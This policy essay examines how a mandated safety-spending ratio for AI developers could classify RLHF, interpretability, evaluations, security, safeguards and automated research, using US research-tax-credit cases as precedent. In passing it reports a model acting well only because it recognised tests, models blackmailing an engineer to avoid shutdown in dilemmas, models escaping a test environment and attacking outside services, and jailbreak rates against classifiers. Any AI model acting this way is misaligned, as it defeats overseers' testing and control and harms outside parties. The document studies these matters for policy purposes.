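The comparison an auditor would want is possible for at least some failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving general capability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that the fixes do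 not degrade capabilities.

These projects would pass a net-effect test, but they might add very little to a company's safety share. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip, not counting the compute for the agents. One of the ten failures was violating privacy, which some definitions of safety leave out.

### What interpretability is for

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. Once interpretability researchers have found the pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, they can check when the model is using the concept. They can also strengthen or weaken the pattern, which they call steering, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

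Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a good example of using interpretability for safety, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with this awareness, then subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time, so without interpretability Anthropic might have believed the 0% result.

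Anthropic has also practised auditing a model with a known defect. One group trained the model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams had to investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Google DeepMind's team lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate features.

The same team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now thinks it made significant tactical errors and that the tool didn't justify so much of the field's effort. The money spent on that work would still pass a purpose test, but would earn little or no credit under a net-effect test.

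The capability uses are easier to argue for than to document. A company that knows what a model learned from a round of training, or why it fails at a task, is better placed to train the next one. Some people in AI safety suspect that interpretability teams are under pressure to produce such insights for the rest of the company, but this is speculation about incentives. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of the field, has contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also from universities and from Apollo Research and METR, which evaluate AI systems and have no frontier model of their own to improve.

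The laboratories say the purpose of interpretability research is safety, though their idea of the work has changed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about the chance to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Google DeepMind's team used to aim for a complete account of how a model works. It now picks the problems that seem most useful for making advanced AI go well, and acknowledges that much of this work isn't interpretability in the traditional sense. If a law simply listed "interpretability", it would be unclear whether such work counted.

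Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misbehaviour that doesn't show up in a model's written reasoning, and finding out why models have done things such as attacking real computer systems. This work is easier to connect to safety than the earlier open-ended research, but it is also more useful to the company, which would want to explain an embarrassing incident even if the work didn't count towards the required ratio.

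### RLHF and interpretability under the five tests

| Test | RLHF | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Depends on the project | Usually passes |
| Statutory list | Passes if the list names it | Passes on some lists but not others |
| Additionality | Mostly fails | Passes in part |
| Net effect | Measurable for some training data, disputed overall | Very hard to measure |
| Publication | Passes only if the company gives away valuable methods | Often passes |

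Interpretability does better than RLHF on most of the tests, but not on net effect, because finding a problem doesn't make a model safer until someone acts on it. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a simple comparison of scores would have counted the research as harmful, because measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%. An auditor would have to give credit for better information as well as better behaviour, with no obvious way to measure both on one scale.

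Lists may differ on interpretability, just as the Emerging Technology Observatory and the analysis of conference papers differ on explainability. Interpretability research could also become harder to publish as it moves from general methods to investigations of a company's latest models, because those investigations reveal more about how the company trains them.

The disagreements over interpretability can change the example developer's safety share by at most 3.5 percentage points. Those over RLHF can change it by up to 16 points, so finding a way to divide RLHF spending is more important.

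### Splitting RLHF by its training data

One approach is to count training on refusals and honesty as safety, and training on helpfulness as capability. InstructGPT shows that the topic of a prompt isn't enough to separate the two. Its contractors sorted customers' prompts into uses such as generating text (45.6%), open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%), and none of the categories was about safety. A split by topic would therefore have allocated almost no spending to safety, even though the model became more truthful. A single reward model also learned from all the rankings, so there is no natural way to divide its cost.

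*Teaching Claude Why* is a better test because Anthropic had built datasets specifically for safety. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They used three kinds of safety training: documents and stories about how an AI should behave, example conversations, and reinforcement learning on harmful requests. They could change each one and measure the effect, so safety training is separable at least in the sense that a company can identify it and count its tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

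The number of tokens was a very poor guide to how much safety improved. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three dilemmas. The rate was 22% at the start.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30m | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 29m | About 3% |
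| A larger set of these | About 85m | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3m | About 1% |

The advice data did as well as a dataset 28 times its size, and did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. A law that gave credit by the token would reward the company for using the larger dataset or for padding the smaller one.

Much of the value came from preparing the data. Claude drafted the advice, reviewed it and rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without the final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% rather than about 1%. A fair split would therefore have to include the cost of producing the data, running the experiments that showed which data worked, and training the model.

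The effect of safety training also depends on the rest of the training. Before Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety data consisted of ordinary chats, which was enough for chatbots but not for models that use tools and act on their own. Adding tool descriptions to the safety exercises helped, even though the model didn't need the tools and the users' requests stayed the same. A company that expands its capability training may therefore need new safety data just to keep its models as safe as before, and it is debatable whether a law should count that data as extra safety work or as part of the cost of the new capability.

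Some safety work doesn't fit into separate datasets. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating. The remedy is to fix the rewards, including those in coding and other capability tasks. A split by dataset would classify that work as capability work.

Training labelled as safety can also look more effective than it is. Training models on dilemmas similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests, but not on a separate set of audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Critics of RLHF had long had a similar worry. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies might get different results.

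To make a split that an auditor could check, a company would need to keep at least these records:

- a label for each dataset and training task, with a reason, from before the training began;
- the compute and staff time that went into producing and testing the data;
- the number of tokens the model processed from each source, including the answers it generated during reinforcement learning;
- the results of training the same model with and without the data, for both safety and capability.

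The law would also need a rule for data that serves both safety and capabilities, and for the cost of a training run that uses all the data together. A cautious rule would count the full cost of producing dedicated safety data as safety spending, but only a proportionate share of the training run's cost.

Suppose that safety data accounts for 10% of the example developer's RLHF compute and half of its RLHF staff time. That would add $12m of compute and $20m of staff costs to the $150m it spends on evaluations, interpretability and dedicated safety work, bringing its safety share to 18.2%. To reach 25% without counting any shared costs, it would have to show that $100m of its $160m of RLHF spending was for safety.

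## Evaluations, security, runtime safeguards and automated safety research

The example developer spends $70m on evaluations, and part of its $100m of shared costs goes to security. It also filters its customers' traffic, the cost of which doesn't appear in its research budget, and it may soon hand much of its safety research to AI agents. Any of these activities could be safety work or ordinary business, depending on its purpose.

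### Three kinds of evaluation

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Alignment tests measure how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive people, cheat or exceed its instructions. Performance benchmarks measure how well it does work customers want, such as writing software or reading charts. Most people would count the first two as safety and leave out the benchmarks.

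Companies usually publish all three together in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has 192 pages of test results. Mythos is the same model as Fable, which anyone can use, but it has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

| Chapter | What it covers | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, overall risk from misalignment | 31 |
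| Cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and safeguards against misuse | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 18 |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of agents, and attacks that hide instructions in what they read | 13 |
| Alignment | Deception, cheating during training, honesty, evading monitors | 49 |
| Model welfare | The model's apparent preferences and distress | 27 |
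| Capabilities | Coding, science, office work, healthcare, languages | 40 |

About a fifth of the pages cover ordinary benchmarks. Another 14% cover model welfare, which fits none of the three kinds, so a law would have to specify whether it counts as safety spending.

The number of pages describing an evaluation is a poor guide to its cost. For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran a trial in which 32 people used the model on difficult scientific tasks, and 27 of them said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. A trial like that could easily cost more than an automated benchmark described in the same number of pages.

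The chapters don't cleanly separate safety tests from capability tests either. The catastrophic risk chapter includes designing RNA sequences, and the capabilities chapter includes designing proteins. A drug company would be interested in both results, and an auditor who saw only the tasks would struggle to tell which was the safety test.

Outside evaluators use ordinary benchmarks for safety purposes too. When METR (2026) assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, its evidence included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, largely because of its results in a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Skill at this contest is almost purely a capability, but a regulator worried about recursive self-improvement would want to know about it.

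A single set of cyber tests can serve at least three purposes:

- **Release decisions.** Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released, so the company set Fable's filters cautiously and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. OpenAI similarly restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities of its Astra model.
- **Marketing.** Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws, and high scores help to sell it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists achievements from prerelease testing, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, shortly before it gives the prices.
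- **Training.** If software can score a test automatically, a company can use the same tasks and scores for reinforcement learning, which would make the model better at finding flaws.

The company builds the test suite once, and there is no natural way to divide its cost among these uses. A regulator could instead count a test only if the company had written down beforehand which results would change its release plans or safeguards. The training contest could then count, but a chart-reading benchmark probably wouldn't. The rule would also exclude the tests that companies run on many versions of a model during training just to check progress, while still counting a test that a model had to pass before staff could use it.

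Companies don't always have such thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and he wants to know what score would have triggered its second biological threshold, though he thinks the decisions are usually good. A spending rule would give companies a reason to specify thresholds, but they could set them so high that no result was likely to reach them.

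Some useful testing would hardly show up in the ratio. METR did both assessments under unpaid agreements, so Anthropic probably spent little on them beyond staff time and model access.

### Security

The argument for counting all security spending is that theft can undo other safety work. Fable and Mythos have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so someone who stole Fable's could run it without the filters that make it fit for general release. The Institute for Progress says that AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced, state-backed attackers from stealing weights.

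Security measures can also help contain a model. In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. OpenAI's later *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved models among its precautions for Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the security of model weights and restricted test environments among its defences against misaligned models.

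The argument for counting no security spending is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to protect their trade secrets. A system that stops a competitor from learning a training method does little for the public and may slow the spread of useful safety techniques. These commercial reasons should also grow stronger, since the Institute for Progress expects weights and research findings to become more valuable to rivals as AI research is automated.

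Security can also cost more than all other safety work combined. The research organisation RAND estimates that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50m as a proof of concept and $277–345m at enterprise scale. Without RLHF or shared costs, the example developer's safety share is 15%. If it added a $277m data centre to its budget and counted the full cost as safety spending in one year, its share would rise to 33% with no new research or testing.

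I would expect much of that money to pay for chips and buildings that any data centre needs.

Partial credit would therefore cover only the extra cost of security beyond what a company would buy to protect its secrets, including the cost of containing its own models and defending against governments. A regulator could start from RAND's published guidelines for two security levels aimed at such attackers. According to the Institute for Progress, no commercial AI data centre is close to the higher level, so commercial incentives evidently haven't been enough for companies to reach it.

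Partial credit seems the most sensible of the three, but an auditor would have to estimate what ordinary security would have cost. If $30m of the example developer's shared costs is for security, and $10m of that goes beyond ordinary commercial protection, its safety share would be 18% with full credit, 16% with partial credit and 15% with none.

### Runtime safeguards

Runtime safeguards check what a model is doing while customers use it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among the best documented, screen conversations for attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with.

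Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of its classifiers needed a lot of compute. The next version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers estimated this increase by using the average length of 1,000 real exchanges to calculate how much text each classifier would have to process.

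Anthropic then greatly reduced the compute the system needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together. This caught more attacks but used about 50% more compute. It then added a lightweight classifier to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier that uses more compute. Finally, it replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content and needs almost no extra compute.

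| System | Extra compute | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 23.7% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both | About 36% | 9 |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | About 7% | 9 |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | About 1% | 5 |

The two middle cost figures are rough because they come from applying the reported cost ratios to the original 23.7%. The jailbreak rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. But the final system is clearly far cheaper, and there is no sign that it is less safe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use.

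The percentage depends partly on which model the safeguard protects. Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. The same filter would add a smaller percentage to a more expensive model. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4.0.

A spending ratio could make this improvement look like a decline in safety. Suppose the example developer also spends $1,000m on serving customers, and the law includes that money in the total. The first version of the classifiers would add $237m, giving the developer $387m of safety spending out of $2,237m, or 17.3%. The final version would add only $10m, giving it $160m out of $2,010m, or 8%.

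One could defend this result, since the company can spend the $227m it saved on other safety work. But it would have to spend all of it that way just to keep its old share, which would leave it little financial reason to make safeguards more efficient. Efficiency also matters for safety. Cunningham and colleagues say that the original system's cost and refusals made it less practical to deploy.

Counting running costs would also reward sales, because if the company had twice as many customers, it would spend twice as much on classifiers without doing any new safety work.

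A regulator could avoid both problems by counting the cost of developing safeguards but leaving the cost of running them out of the ratio. It could then set a separate standard for how well they must work. The drawback is that companies would get no credit for choosing to do a lot of expensive monitoring. For example, to detect misaligned behaviour, OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, rather than a sample. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

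Some ways of monitoring are cheaper. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, notes that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner uses small classifiers to decide what to examine, and sometimes runs asynchronously so that users don't have to wait. A regulator could give companies a fixed credit per query for any safeguard that passed its tests, and let them keep any savings from cheaper monitoring. But the ratio would no longer measure actual spending, and someone would have to keep the credit up to date.

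### Automated safety research

The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for 5 to 7 days. The models achieved a 97% improvement, and the researchers achieved 23%.

A company can hire safety researchers only so fast, so what it pays them is at least a rough measure of effort. But a company $100m short of its required safety spending in December could run thousands of AI agents on slight variations of one experiment. The work would be about safety and the compute bill would be real, but the company might learn almost nothing.

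Volume would still show what the company had given up, because the company could have used the chips for something else. That is enough if the aim is to slow capabilities, as AI Futures Project wants. If the aim is to make models safer, a regulator also needs evidence that the company cares about the results. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how often people review or intervene in the agents' work, for each type of task. An auditor should be suspicious if people regularly checked the capability agents' work but rarely checked the safety agents' work.

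Automation also changes how much research a given share of resources produces. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If automation does speed up capabilities more, a company could devote the same 25% of its compute to safety every year while its safety research fell further behind its capabilities research.

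It would also be harder to tell the two kinds of work apart, because the same agents can do both. The Institute for Progress suggests sorting activities by what they are for:

- automated research that is likely to pose severe risks, which companies would have incentives to move resources away from once it passed some threshold;
- spreading existing capabilities, by serving customers or developing new applications;
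- research that makes further automation safer, by improving the models or making society more resilient.

Only the last category would count towards a safety minimum. The institute designed this scheme to decide where resources should go in an emergency, and it leaves gaps when used for accounting. For example, capability research below the threshold doesn't fit any of the categories, and the institute doesn't propose a specific threshold.

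The same work can also fall into different categories. An agent that finds flaws in open-source software for free makes society more resilient. If it does this for a paying customer, it spreads existing capabilities, and if the AI company uses the results to train a model that is better at hacking, the work is capability research. Resilience work could also use a great deal of compute. One project the institute recommends would have AI rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code.

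The institute's other lists don't separate safety work from capability work. One divides research tasks into engineering, designing and running experiments, and managing the work, but safety and capability teams do all three. The institute also wants companies to report how much compute they use for pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers, with no separate line for safety.

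The most useful evidence is probably the instructions people give the agents. These are written down when the work starts, so if the company keeps complete records, they are harder to reinterpret later than a researcher's memory of a project. But a company could tell an agent to make training more efficient "for alignment experiments" and then use the result everywhere.

The institute itself says that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only for alignment "may be impossible to verify in principle". It was discussing agreements between rivals who don't trust each other, such as the US and China. An auditor with a legal right to interview staff and read the instructions would be in a much better position, but probably still couldn't classify every job.

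### Work that other laws already require

Some of this spending is already compulsory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models. Under its compliance framework for SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, Anthropic hires or invites outside testers, whose findings contribute to its decisions about whether to launch a model. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

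The case for excluding work that other laws already require is that it isn't additional, since the public would get it anyway. If a company could count it, part of the safety minimum would pay for compliance with those laws, and each new law would leave less for anything else. Lawyers and reporting staff could also replace researchers.

The case against excluding legally required testing is partly practical. Anthropic uses the same tests for its own safety policy and its legal compliance framework, and would presumably run many of them without the law. An auditor would have to decide how much testing the law strictly required, and laws that require a risk framework rarely specify this. If a law also required companies to follow their frameworks, those that committed to the most testing would lose the most credit.

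Exclusion would also penalise companies when good practice became law. Suppose other laws require $20m of the example developer's evaluations. Excluding these would reduce its safety share from 15% to 13%. If a new law then made another $20m of its existing tests compulsory, its share would fall to 11%, even though it was doing the same work. Companies would have a new reason to oppose testing requirements, and the minimum would be harder to reach for those subject to European rules.

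A reasonable compromise would be to exclude the cost of preparing and filing reports required by law, but count the tests and safeguards those reports describe. If lawmakers wanted the minimum ratio to fund additional work, they could set it higher from the start.

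## How tax law decides what counts as research

Since 1981 the United States has given companies a tax credit for research, which gives them a reason to describe ordinary work as research. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the courts have had to decide which claims to accept. Their experience is the closest thing to a long-running test of how to classify spending under a safety ratio, although the work involved is very different.

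The credit comes from section 41 of the tax code and rewards growth in research spending. PolicyRisk's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities* reproduces the statute, which contains two formulas. Under the simpler one, a company gets 14% of its research spending above half its average for the previous three years. If it spent $100m in each of those years and $120m this year, it gets 14% of $70m, or $9.8m.

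### The four-part test

Work counts as research only if it meets four requirements:

1. The spending is research spending under another section of the code, 174A, which covers research "in the experimental or laboratory sense".
2. The aim is to discover information that is technological in nature, meaning that the work relies on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences.
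3. The company intends to use the information in a new or improved "business component", which is a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells or uses.
4. Substantially all of the activities are part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Under the Treasury's rules, in eCFR's *§ 1.41-4 Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, a project can count as research only if the company was uncertain at the start about whether it could make what it wanted, how to make it, or what the right design was. The answer doesn't have to be new to the field, and the project doesn't have to succeed.

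This is a purpose test, but the company must also show that it identified and evaluated alternatives for resolving the uncertainty. In one of the Treasury's examples, a company needs software to spread requests across its web servers, picks a standard method without testing any others, and gets no credit. In another, the existing methods can't handle the company's traffic, so it designs and tests several new ones, and that work qualifies.

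A safety law could use the same structure. A developer would be doing safety research if it compared five ways of training a model to refuse help with weapons without knowing which would work, but not if it bought a standard content filter and switched it on. Christiano similarly suggests that each alignment project should come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, but the tax rule goes further by requiring a comparison of alternatives.

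### The 80% rule and smaller components

"Substantially all" means at least 80% of the research activities on a component, measured by cost or on some other reasonable and consistent basis. If a component reaches 80%, the rest of its research activities can count too, provided that they meet the first requirement and no exclusion applies. In the Treasury's example, all of a carmaker's work on a redesign qualifies because 85% of it is testing different hoods and air intakes, even though the other 15% involves no experiment.

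If the whole component fails the tests for research, the shrinking-back rule lets the company apply them to a smaller part of it. For example, a motorcycle engine may fail because most of the work on it was routine, but the company can then apply the tests to the new carburettor inside it. It can keep going until a part passes or there is nothing smaller to test.

An AI developer would naturally start with a whole new model, which would fail because most of the work on it is for capability. Post-training as a whole would probably fail too, but a set of experiments on refusing dangerous requests might pass. The rule therefore gives a company partial credit for a mixed project without anyone choosing an arbitrary percentage.

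The 80% rule also lets a developer pad its safety spending by attaching $2m of capability work to every $8m of safety work and counting the full $10m. If the example developer did this with its $150m of evaluations, interpretability and dedicated safety work, it could report $187.5m, and its safety share would rise from 15% to 18.75%. I'd drop this part of the rule and count only the work that passes.

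Companies also have to prove the fraction. In the 2023 case *Little Sandy Coal*, a shipbuilder's parent company claimed credits for 11 new vessels. The court examined two of them, and Grant Thornton explains that the company relied on each being made mostly of new components. The Tax Court and then the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the 80% refers to activities, not physical parts. According to Justia's *Little Sandy Coal Co., Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023), the company had never built a drydock before and the vessels were the first of their class, but it still claimed more than it could prove.

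An AI developer might similarly argue that a training project was for safety because 80% of the examples in its dataset concerned dangerous requests. Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, the developer would have to show what its staff and chips were doing and how much of that was safety work. The shipbuilder lost partly because taxpayers have to prove that they qualify for a credit. A safety law would need to state explicitly that developers bear the same burden, because a court hearing a penalty case might otherwise expect the regulator to prove that the work didn't count.

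### Exclusions, and the safety work they would remove

Section 41 excludes some work that would otherwise qualify as research. The table gives examples of how similar exclusions might affect AI safety work.

| Excluded from the research credit | Safety work that might be lost |
|---|---|
| Routine testing for quality control | Running the same weapons tests on every new model |
| Work after commercial production begins, including debugging | Fixing a jailbreak that users found in a released model |
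| Routine data collection | Logging how often customers try to misuse a model |
| Research in the social sciences | Studying whether people become dependent on a chatbot |
| Research outside the United States | Anything done by a safety team in London |
| Research that someone else funds | Evaluations under a government contract |

Most people would want at least the first two of these to count towards a safety minimum. Meanwhile, a project comparing five ways to make pretraining cheaper could easily pass the four-part test, because the credit depends on whether work is uncertain and experimental, not on whom it protects. A regulator who copied section 41 would accept much of the example developer's capability research and reject much of its evaluation work.

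The tax definition could still be useful as a second test, after a separate test of whether the work concerns safety. Using both tests would suit a law about safety research better than one about risk mitigation, because much mitigation is routine.

The exclusion for funded research is probably worth copying, because it stops two organisations from counting the same money. In *Smith v. Commissioner*, a June 2026 case about an architectural partnership, the Tax Court allowed credits only for research expenses that exceeded the payments the firm received, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court revisits funded research rules in design credit dispute*. Under the same rule, if a government paid the example developer $30m for evaluations that cost $40m, the developer could count $10m.

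Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, notes that a company with no substantial rights in the results of research gets no tax credit for it, and that a payment that depends on the research succeeding doesn't count as funding. A developer could therefore try to write its contracts so that the customer appeared to be buying a result and the developer kept the credit.

### A fixed percentage for dual-use software

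The tax rules directly address one kind of dual-use work, which is software that serves both a company's own administration and its customers. Administrative software has to meet a stricter standard than software for dealing with customers. When software does both, the company first separates out any part that only serves customers. If the remainder meets the ordinary research tests, and the company reasonably expects customers and other outsiders to account for at least 10% of its use, the company can count 25% of the cost of that remainder without meeting the stricter standard.

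The same approach would work for RLHF. In the earlier example, the developer could identify $32m of its $160m RLHF spending as dedicated to safety. If the other $128m met the 10% condition, a quarter of it would count, adding another $32m. With the $150m from other safety work, the total would be $214m, a safety share of 21.4%.

With a fixed percentage, people would argue about whether a reward model meets the 10% condition, which would be worth $32m, rather than whether it is 30% or 40% for safety. The regulation in the eCFR suggests measuring use by processing time or the amount of data transferred, for example, but Anthropic's experiments with differently sized datasets showed that these are poor measures of safety.

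### Union Carbide and costs that a company would have paid anyway

In 1994 and 1995 Union Carbide ran experiments at two chemical plants in Louisiana while making products for sale. In one, it treated its furnaces with a compound meant to prevent a build-up of coke, a by-product that damages equipment. In another, it tried a new catalyst for polyethylene in 19 production runs. The company claimed a tax credit for all the supplies used during the experiments, including raw materials it would have bought anyway to make products that it sold as usual.

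The Tax Court accepted these two projects as research but refused to count the ordinary raw materials. It rejected a third project because the company hadn't properly analysed or compared the data it collected. Mondaq reports that the court examined about $55m of claimed spending across the case and allowed $1,045.

The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed in *Union Carbide v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Korman, 2012). It held that the company could claim only for additional supplies that it used for the research. Congress had created the credit to overcome companies' reluctance to pay for research, so paying for supplies they needed anyway would be an "unintended windfall". This is an additionality test for individual costs rather than whole projects, which makes it much easier to apply.

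Suppose the example developer tries a new way of removing dangerous biology from its training data during a $100m commercial training run. The filtering and some extra tests account for $4m of that. If the whole run counted as safety, the developer's share would rise from 15% to 25%, enough to meet the minimum. If only the extra cost counted, as in Union Carbide, the share would be 15.4%.

The smaller figure seems clearly better to me, because the developer was going to train the model anyway and $96m of the cost would have been the same without the experiment. But the rule can give a developer more credit for a small experiment than for one at full scale. If the developer trained a small separate model for $10m, just for the experiment, it could count the full $10m, even though it would probably learn more about the models people use from the full-scale experiment.

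It is less clear that US courts would apply the extra-cost rule to this experiment. In February 2026 the Tax Court decided *George v. Commissioner*, about a poultry company that had tested new feeds and vaccines on its flocks. The court let the company count the full cost of raising its test chickens because they were a "pilot model", a version of a product that a company makes to resolve uncertainty about it (KPMG, 2026). The company would presumably have fed those chickens anyway. The cases seem to differ because the poultry company was trying to produce a better chicken, while Union Carbide was trying to improve how it made its products.

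Most safety experiments are also attempts to produce a better model. A developer could therefore describe its entire commercial model as a pilot model for safer AI and claim the full $100m. To count only extra costs, a safety law would need an explicit rule that covers products as well as processes.

The rule is also disputed within tax law. J.G. Boswell, a large farming company in California, claimed $17.1m of research spending for 2014, including the ordinary costs of growing crops on its experimental plots. The IRS allowed $0.9m. Tidgren's *Research Credits on the Farm* explains that both sides agree all 55 of the company's trials in 2013 and 2014 were research, so the case is only about which costs count. The IRS argues that 47 of the trials were about the growing process. It relies heavily on the company's own reports, many of which gave higher yields or lower costs as the aim. The court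 trial began in November 2025, and the decision is pending.

The National Association of Manufacturers (2026) and the American Chemistry Council filed a brief supporting Boswell. They argue that the statute covers "any amount" a company pays for supplies used in research, with no exception for supplies it would have bought anyway. They also point out that the Second Circuit deferred to the IRS's interpretation in 2012, and that the Supreme Court has since overruled one of the doctrines behind that deference and narrowed the other. One of the Second Circuit judges, Rosemary Pooler, thought Congress might well have intended to cover such supplies, but she joined the decision because the statute wasn't clear enough to rule out the IRS's view.

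Legislators who want an extra-cost rule for AI would do better to put it in the statute than to leave it to a regulator, because a developer with $100m at stake will have a strong reason to challenge a regulator's rule.

### Research that began with the claim

*George* also shows what happens when a company classifies its work after doing it. In 2014 the company hired a consultancy, alliantgroup, to look for research in its past operations. The consultants identified seven trials between 2012 and 2014 and $63.0m of research spending, mostly on feed. Judge Greaves (2026) asked in *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, "which came first, the research or the research credit study?"

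He allowed $14.3m, or 23% of the claim. According to Tidgren, the results for the individual trials depended mainly on records from the time:

- The consultants described an experiment with higher doses of an antiparasitic drug, but the feed records didn't show any change in dose, so the company got nothing.
- The company compared a new genetic line of chickens with its existing one, using test and control flocks. The court allowed the $0.4m that this cost.
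- A trial that combined a vaccine with an antibiotic qualified for 2012, at $5.1m. The court disallowed the 2013 spending because the 2012 results had already resolved the uncertainty.

The company tracked the cost of each flock to a fraction of a penny and used the figures to run the business, but for most of the trials it lacked evidence that anyone had planned a comparison. AI developers also keep many records for ordinary reasons, and a consultant who looked through a year of training runs could probably present many of them as safety research. An auditor should ask what the team changed to test its idea, and when it decided to do so.

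However, the court didn't insist on perfect records. According to the National Law Review, it rejected the IRS's rigid demands for proof under the 80% rule and accepted that a company could experiment on real production. A safety regulator could also be flexible about the form of the evidence but still require that it predate the claim.

I would be more careful about copying the decision on the repeated trial. Once a company knows that a safety method works, using it on the next model is no longer research, but it may be the most valuable safety work the company does. It can also be hard to know when the uncertainty is over, because a method that stopped one model from deceiving its users might not work on a more capable one.

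The company escaped a penalty despite what Greaves called a gross overvaluation, because it had relied on its advisers in good faith. He cited *Suder* (2014), in which the Tax Court had accepted another taxpayer's reliance on the same consultancy, though a 2023 decision had reached the opposite conclusion. If a safety law had the same defence, a developer could pay a consultant for a generous classification and risk little more than having to correct the figure.

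### Reporting each project on Form 6765

Companies claim the research credit on Form 6765. *Section G is Here* (Meadows, 2026), a piece for accountants, argues that keeping the credit has always been harder than claiming it, and gets much harder with returns for 2026. For tax years beginning after 2025, most companies have to complete the form's Section G, which breaks down their research spending by business component. Section G was optional for 2025, and the IRS will start processing the compulsory versions in 2027.

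The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) tell companies to list their components from the most expensive down until they have covered 80% of their research spending or listed 50 components. They report everything else as one figure. For each component on the list, they give separate amounts for:

- the wages of people who do the research, supervise it directly or directly support it;
- supplies;
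- rented computers;
- outside contractors.

Each component's name should match the company's own books so that an examiner can trace it. Some small companies are exempt.

A similar form would be a good start for a safety ratio. The example developer would have to list projects covering $120m of its $150m of safety work, and an auditor could choose some to examine. But the limit of 50 projects would have to be removed, because a developer that divided its safety work into 500 projects of equal size would have to describe only 10% of it. A company also has reason to leave its weakest claims off the list, so the auditor should be able to sample unlisted projects too.

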